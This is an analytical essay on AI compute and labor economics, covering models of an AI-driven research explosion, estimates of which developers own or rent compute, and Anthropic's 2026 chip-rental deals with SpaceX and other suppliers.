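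The frontier developers' own figures support this. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a percentage point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends its mid-priced Opus 5.5 for most tasks and smaller models for simple, high-volume work. He would save Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks.

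Having many copies also helps in a search where one success is enough and a machine can recognize it. Examples are writing code that has thorough tests, looking for a proof that software can check, and looking for security flaws, where a program can test whether an attack works. For these jobs a success rate of 1 percent may be acceptable, and a larger compute stock directly yields more discoveries. The advantage of a better model may also be short-lived. Stewart reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was only six or seven months behind the closed ones in cybersecurity.

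### When quality wins

The argument for quality is strongest where people have to check the work. Anthropic could test the attack on HAWK by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. If a thousand weaker copies had each proposed an AES attack, checking them all at that pace would have taken about 160 person-years. Extra chips would have produced more proposals without speeding up the researchers' checking.

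An owner also needs a model that is right the first time for legal advice, business strategy and planning experiments, where a bad answer can look good and its consequences may appear only much later. OpenAI says that on a test of financial questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. One answer from Astra is enough for those questions, and hundreds of copies of a less reliable model would mostly make the owner less sure which answer is right.

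A few stronger copies also do better than many weaker ones on problems that the weaker model has no real chance of solving, and on long projects whose steps depend on each other and can't be checked along the way. A few tasks of this kind can hold up a large amount of easier work. For example, a company gains very little from having 50 times as many coding agents if they write excellent code for the wrong product.

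Better models may also make larger teams more useful. Anthropic had Fable 5.2 design an operating system from an empty folder, and the model coordinated over 1,000 agents for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The result starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and network driver. The demonstration doesn't show how a single agent or a weaker coordinator would have done. Software is also a favorable case, because agents can test each part as they write it.

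Owners with access to several models can combine them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta built its Muse Ember model to do repetitive work while a bigger model plans. Muse Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $8 for Fable 5.2. Suppose 95 percent of a project is routine and the rest needs the top model. At those prices, using the cheap model for the routine part lets the same budget pay for 16 times as many projects. An actor that has only the cheap model cannot finish any of these projects, because each needs the top model for the remaining 5 percent.

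## AI research done by large numbers of copies

A large AI workforce could matter most in AI research, because its results can make the next workforce larger or better. If the copies find a way to run their model on half the compute, twice as many can run on the same chips. If they find a better training method, the next generation of copies does better work. Either way, the next improvement may come sooner. If this acceleration sustains itself without additional chips, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion.

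The loop does not have to accelerate, because each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to it. A standard growth model then gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. On a steady trend, λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, so past data offer a rough test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts both rates at about threefold a year, which makes the ratio about 1, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

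### A production function for research

AI research also needs experiments. A new training method can look good on paper and fail when someone trains a model with it, and training even a small model takes chips. Much of the debate therefore uses a formula with two inputs:

R = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × (L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Research effort |
| E | Experimental compute |
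| L | Cognitive labor, here the number of AI researchers |
| a | Weight of experiments relative to labor, here one half |
| λ | Parallelization penalty: at 1 there is none, and at 0.5 it takes four times the researchers to double useful labor |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution: how easily labor can replace experiments |

If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no number of researchers can break through. (Some authors apply λ to research effort as a whole instead of to labor alone.)

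A hundredfold increase in AI labor is not far-fetched. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started below 1 percent. Suppose that a company multiplies its AI researchers by 100, keeps its experimental compute fixed, and has a λ of 0.5. Its useful labor grows tenfold. The table shows what happens to research effort then, and after further increases:

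| Number of copies | Useful labor | Research effort if σ = 0.7 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.4 times | 4.3 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 3.7 times | 30 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 4.5 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 times | Unlimited |

After the first hundredfold increase in copies, the two elasticities give fairly similar results, because the parallelization penalty causes most of the loss. The results diverge as more copies are added. If σ is 0.7, a company with 100 times the copies would gain more research effort by doubling its experimental compute than by multiplying its copies by another 100. Doubling the compute would raise research effort to 3.9 times the original level.

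### How many researchers can work at once

A constant λ implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right. His example is a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

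Trammell, who heads Epoch AI's economics work, modifies the standard growth model so that researchers beyond a certain number contribute nothing until someone invents better ways to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. He calls these methods parallelization technology and counts Anthropic's software for teams of agents as an example.

Research is slowed partly by experiments that have to run one after another. If a project needs 20 rounds of three-day experiments, each based on the results of the last, it takes 60 days however many chips are available, though faster chips would shorten it. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and keep up with each other's results. Copies should find this easier than people do, since they start with the same knowledge and can share all their records, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together.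 But copies also have the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing supply of research effort, the standard forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

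Trammell's study is theoretical, and nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, so the study does not establish which outcome is likely. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and watching for the point where extra agents stop helping.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the elasticity. It takes the two-input formula without a parallelization penalty, holds compute fixed and lets labor grow without limit. The result is the fastest possible pace of software progress, compared with the pace today:

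| σ | ρ | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. If these values applied to AI research, they would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought finds a cap below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times doubtful. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could design much better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimize all of the developer's software. Forethought concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

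It also gives reasons to distrust the figures from other industries. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a developer could run more experiments on the same chips.

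A skeptic could respond that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that these grow along with the models. Forethought replies that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the previous ten years, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet software progress did not slow.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a very fast explosion, in which software gains within a year are equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute. The main weakness of the paper, which Forethought calls a rough research note, is that its range for ρ rests on a judgment about which speed limits sound plausible. With 1,000 times the labor, research would go about 10 times as fast at one end of the preferred range (ρ = −0.2) and 32 times as fast at the other (ρ = 0).

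In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace people with compute should spend a larger share of its budget on compute, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should spend a smaller share.

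Measured this way, σ was about 2.6, so labor and compute looked like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing each company's raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, and estimated σ at about −0.1. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is close enough to zero that statistical error could explain it. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

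Whitfill and Wu reached opposite conclusions about the same four companies depending on how they defined an experiment, and this choice is the main weakness of the study. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. Their headcounts include people who do no research. According to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have since argued that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realize and needs experiments.

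### Chips for researchers or for experiments

The hundredfold example left experimental compute untouched, as if the extra copies needed no chips. In a real company, every chip that runs an AI researcher is a chip that cannot run an experiment. Suppose that a company uses 10 percent of its research chips for AI researchers and 90 percent for experiments. If it moves to an even split, it gets five times as many researchers and loses 44 percent of its experiments. With λ at 0.5, the effect on research effort is:

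| Share of chips running researchers | σ = 0.7 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| 90 percent | 0.34 | 1.07 |

Even if labor can replace experiments fairly easily, the company gains little by giving most of its chips to researchers. If labor is a poor substitute, the even split gains almost nothing and the split in the last row does very badly. This is why Dean's forecast for AI 2027 allocated only 6 percent of the leading developer's compute to researchers.

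A company can run more AI researchers without taking chips from experiments by turning customers away or by reducing the compute its models need.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that research teams rarely run out of uses for chips. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Compute use by other models rose to offset about 85 percent of the drop.

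### Tasks that the copies cannot do

The two-input formula has another problem. If only the total amount of labor counts, then enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research institute GovAI, gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds the implication implausible.

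His model divides research into many tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do. Copies add labor only to the others, and people have to do the rest. The number of human researchers is fixed, so this limits how much unlimited copies could achieve:

maximum research effort = (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

In this formula, σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies raise research effort at most about sixfold. The limit is 35-fold at 75 percent of tasks and about 370-fold at 90 percent. A better model that raises the share from 50 to 90 percent can therefore increase research effort more than any number of copies of the old model could.

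But a better model alone is not enough for an explosion. If it can do more tasks but the company can't run more copies, the same copies have to cover more work. Tadepalli finds that an explosion happens only if AI quickly takes over the remaining tasks and each chip also does more and more work on the tasks already automated.

Tadepalli estimated both rates from recent trends and ran 200,000 simulations with different assumptions. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of them, a figure that he says is not a probability. In 80 percent, the work done per chip was the tighter constraint. This favors the side of the debate that stresses the number of copies, though he counts doing a task better, not just running more copies, as more work per chip. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion that the simulations allow.

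Cunningham and colleagues treat human researchers, experimental compute, and compute for running AI researchers as separate inputs. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly calculate from engineers' reported productivity that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, and that it has been rising.

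These models mostly hold the number of chips fixed. If better AI also raises income, the extra income can pay for more research and more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

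### Better experiments instead of more copies

Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a week. If each copy proposes one experiment a week, 1,000 copies keep the chips busy. Another 9,000 copies whose ideas are no better would add 9,000 proposals a week, but the chips could still run only 1,000 experiments. The extra copies would help only if someone could pick out the best 1,000 of the 10,000 proposals.

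Models have not been especially good at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for people. The researchers could themselves be wrong about which project would succeed. Until copies have better judgment, a company may want only enough of them to keep the chips it uses for experiments busy.

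A counterargument is that AI judgment is improving, and that a copy with good judgment saves compute. Needing half as many experiments to reach a result has the same effect as having twice as many chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgment on eight AI research tasks, ranging from choosing training data to making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment to a separate coding agent, which wrote the code, ran the experiment on a single H100, and reported the results. Every model used the same coding agent, so differences in score came from the models' choice of experiments and the conclusions they drew.

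Each run had up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets. They compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed roughly 17 hours of experiments for what took an expert 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

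If this advantage carried over to a whole company, it could matter more than having vastly more copies. With σ at 0.7 and λ at 0.5, running 100 times as many copies raises research effort 2.4-fold. If each experiment also yields 2.3 times as much, the total increase is 4.3-fold. Without better experiments, even 10,000 times as many copies would raise research effort by less than that.

The result may not carry over fully to frontier research, which rarely provides the quick and reliable scores that these tasks did. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had worked with the scores visible. The benchmark also gives researchers a problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether they can choose a good one. And because each run used one chip for one experiment at a time, the 2.3 figure means less time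 on the same hardware and doesn't show how well Opus 5.5 would plan a thousand experiments to run at once.

The models also won without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the efficient runs combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none introduced a new component. Of the human experts' submissions, 72 percent combined known methods and none contained an invention, so the tasks may not have required one. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

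The best models' efficiency on the benchmark has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results has doubled only every 15 months or so. If the efficiency trend continued and applied to frontier research, the median date for superintelligence in one forecasting model would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation.

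Extra compute can also somewhat improve a model's research judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent, though the interval includes zero, and the total cost rose by 53 percent. The extra thinking isn't worth its cost for an experiment on a single chip, since 40 hours on an H100 cost only about $100. For an experiment on thousands of chips, it would add very little to the total cost.

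### What OpenAI's researchers use

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each person. Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

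This workforce is tiny compared with what the chips could support. At the same rate, even 10,000 researchers would keep only about 10,000 agents running at once, while a one-gigawatt data center could run about 23 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's own models take more compute, and most of its chips have other uses, but those differences can hardly explain a gap this large. Something other than chip capacity must be limiting how many agents OpenAI runs.

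Human attention may be one bottleneck. Over the six months to July, agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output went into high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, as expected if agents make experiments easier to run. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so the record could be due as much to more chips as to more agents. OpenAI describes compute as a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

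## Which companies hold and use the compute

OpenAI rents nearly all of the chips it uses, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, uses perhaps half of it. A ranking of chip owners therefore differs a lot from a ranking of chip users, and neither shows who can decide what the chips run or who can take them away.

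### Five developers at the end of 2025

The best estimates of use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover the compute that five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
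| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent |

It is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), probably had the least of the five companies.

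OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. This gives about 920 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.75 million H100e at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 gives a similar total of 1.64 million. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes power for cooling and other building equipment. If it does, OpenAI had only a little over a million H100e.

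The Anthropic figure depends on a guess by OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. It may have spent less because its growth came late in the year and because many of its chips are Amazon's Trainium2, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Two Amazon sites that probably serve Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e between them, so a total above a million for Anthropic is plausible.

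The number of chips Google and Meta own is less uncertain than how each company divides them. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which 69 percent were probably running. Epoch AI attributes 46 percent of those running chips to DeepMind, though the share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and used roughly half of its working chips for recommending posts and advertisements rather than for its AI lab. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published the number of chips at its two main sites.

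It isn't always clear what counts as a developer's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI cannot switch to research. Before 2026 OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue from those services, and since April 2026 it has received none. Counting those chips as OpenAI's might raise its total compute by up to a quarter.

All five totals are now out of date. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. If each dollar buys at least as much compute as before, OpenAI would end the year with more than 5 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending has been rising fourfold per year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million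 in all of 2023.

### Most compute goes elsewhere

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded in May that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were working, and the five medians in the table add up to 38 percent of that. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were working. The longer delay also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta, so the five would have had about 47 percent, still just under half.

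On the one-quarter assumption, Google had about 1.8 million H100e for purposes other than DeepMind's models, including chips it rented to customers such as Anthropic. Meta used about 0.8 million for its recommendations. That leaves more than 7 million H100e that no one has traced in detail. Epoch AI suggests that smaller language-model developers and companies running open-weight models use much of this compute. Other likely users are developers of models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, on an unknown scale.

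Companies could use much of this compute to run agents if agents earned more than its current uses. A chip that Meta uses to pick advertisements counts toward the company's compute stock, but no one would call its work AI labor. A company's total compute is therefore a better guide to how many agents it could run than to how many it runs now.

### Could two companies take 80 percent?

The five developers' share may rise quickly. In an illustration that it calls naive, Epoch AI gives OpenAI and Anthropic a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and lets their stock quadruple each year while the world's triples. Their share after t years is then:

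share = 20 percent × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The companies' combined share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 percent within five. After two years, each company would have about 18 percent. Dean similarly expected each of the two or three largest companies to use 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2027.

The five-year result depends almost entirely on a small difference between two growth rates:

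| Growth of the two companies, per year | Growth of the world's stock, per year | Their share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 84 percent |
| 4-fold | 3.3-fold | 52 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 43 percent |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 20 percent |

The 3.3-fold rate is the average growth of the world's capacity since 2022, so the second row is at least as well supported as the first. But peak compute grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it kept growing at that rate and the two companies kept quadrupling, they would reach 80 percent in just over three years.

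OpenAI's own forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027 implies a slower rise. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, the company's power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. With the usual improvement in chips, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year, only slightly faster than the world's.

Other companies' share of compute would also have to shrink. In the fifth year of the projection, compute outside OpenAI and Anthropic grows by only 28 percent, while the two companies' stock quadruples. All other companies would end up with 16 percent of the world's compute, a smaller share than DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI alone used at the end of 2025. Google would have to rent out most of its chips or buy far fewer. It might do so if DeepMind fell well behind, but there is no reason in the projection to expect that.

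Even tripling the world's stock every year would soon become very expensive. The largest data center builders raised their investment by about 70 percent in 2025, and total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Five more years of 70 percent growth would bring it to about $14 trillion. Epoch AI similarly argues that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the available compute, investment would have to more than double each year for their compute to keep quadrupling, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

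### Rationing in 2026

Anthropic had too few chips for its customers in the spring of 2026. Amodei told a developer conference in May that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic limited how much its subscribers could use Claude in any five-hour period and tightened the limit on its coding agent at busy times. The company also moved toward charging by usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

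Other companies were also short of compute. OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, to free compute for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). The price of Nvidia compute rose about 48 percent over a few months, according to the same article, while Epoch AI puts the increase in GPU-hour prices at around 30 percent. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but even that wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

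Usage caps are good evidence that more chips would have meant more AI labor for customers, but weaker evidence that Anthropic had no chips to give them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. At least two thirds went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all this work. It could have doubled the compute serving customers by moving over about 40 percent of what it used for other purposes, but that would have slowed work on its next models.

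Some chips sat idle even during the shortage, including some in a data center near Memphis, Tennessee, that belonged to one of Anthropic's competitors.

### Renting Colossus 1

SpaceX's Colossus 1 has about 200,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips, for a total of about 280,000 H100e. Elon Musk's company built the site in 2024 to train its AI model, Grok, but Grok had too few users to fill it. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion.

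SpaceX also had less use for Colossus 1 in training. Musk said that training had already moved to Colossus 2, a larger site nearby, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. These problems matter much less for inference, because sessions for different customers don't need to exchange data across sites.

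In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at Colossus 1. The same day, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding agent and removed the tighter limits at busy times. Later that month, SpaceX disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2.

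The deal was expensive. It covered about 325,000 GPUs, or roughly 520,000 H100e if those outside Colossus 1 were Blackwells:

$15 billion ÷ (520,000 H100e × 8,760 hours) = about $3.30 per H100e-hour

Three-year contracts in August 2025 had cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour. Google then agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for another 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Perhaps the clearest sign of how scarce chips were is that even Google agreed to rent them at this price. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a smaller customer, the developer Reflection AI, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029.

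By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had expanded their deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December. At the original price per chip, that would pay for about 800,000 GPUs, or 1.3 million H100e with the same mix of chips. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites' total to about 2.1 million. After Anthropic's and Google's shares, SpaceXAI would have around half a million left. Anthropic would get fewer chips if SpaceX charged more for the later ones, but SpaceXAI may well still use less of SpaceX's compute than Anthropic does.

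### Who commands the agents

At the rates Nvidia reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Colossus 1's 200,000 Hopper chips could run about 280,000 agents, and its 30,000 Blackwells could run about 1.7 million if they performed as well as GB300s. Running all week, these two million or so agents would work as many hours as more than 8 million full-time employees. This estimate is probably too high, since many of the Hoppers are H100s, which have less memory than the H200s in Nvidia's test, and Claude may need more compute than DeepSeek's model. SpaceX, Anthropic and Anthropic's customers each have some claim to command these agents.

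Customers decide what most of the agents serving them work on. A company that pays for tokens can set a thousand agents to rewriting its software and move them to something else the same day. But Anthropic sets the prices and rules, and decides how much compute customers get in total and how much it keeps for itself. Customers who are willing to pay may still have to wait, as they did under the usage caps.

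SpaceX can take back the compute it supplies to Anthropic. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data center controls how AI gets used. Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though it is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. He later wrote that if compute got very tight, "we might need it back at some point," according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). The contract lets either side leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and Musk said SpaceX asked for the short term.

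Taking the chips back would not give SpaceX the use of Claude. It could find another tenant or run Grok on them, though Grok previously had too few users to fill the site. In a June letter to the US stock-market regulator, SpaceX said other customers would easily take the capacity, given the shortage. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the letter and notes that a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX risks little by threatening to leave while chips are scarce, but in a glut it would be the more dependent of the two companies.

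Anthropic has the most control day to day, because only it can run Claude on the chips. SpaceX has more power over a period of months, though the October terms reduced that power somewhat by delaying the earliest notice to January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other.

### What a sought-after model can rent

SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A* that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack", meaning chips, data centers and power. Its deal with Anthropic fits that view poorly. SpaceX controlled the chips, but they went to Anthropic because customers wanted Claude. When companies can rent compute freely, a better model brings in revenue to pay for more of it, so a large compute stock is partly a result of having a good model.

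Renting doesn't add to the total stock of chips, however, so every chip Anthropic rents is unavailable to someone else. The total stock still limits how much AI labor all companies can command together, and the quality of their models affects each company's share.

It also takes time to turn a good model into a large compute stock. OpenAI told investors that its lead in compute was an advantage over Anthropic. The journalist taekim, who reported this in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, expected Anthropic to pay for having underestimated demand, and it did. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, but in the third quarter of 2026 it had to add $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Its revenue per dollar of compute had risen from $0.40 in early 2025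 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, but fell to around $1.70 in the third, on revenue of about $17 billion and compute spending of nearly $10 billion.

To avoid another shortage, Anthropic has signed contracts on a scale that only a company expecting very rapid growth could justify. It also plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on further Google-designed chips, without a fixed dollar commitment, according to Hindustan Times. The largest of the other deals in its stock-market filing of October 26 are:

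| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161 billion | After five years | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
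| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly |

Anthropic left its total spending commitments blank in an October filing, then reported them as $895.4 billion in an amended filing a week later, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. About half of that falls due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion within 12 months of September 2026. The 12-month figure is about 1.7 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate, so if its compute needs keep quadrupling each year, it will have to buy much more at short notice.

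Some of the contracts pay for ordinary processors, which agents need to run their tools. Anthropic agreed to rent $11.6 billion worth of this capacity from Akamai, according to DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*.

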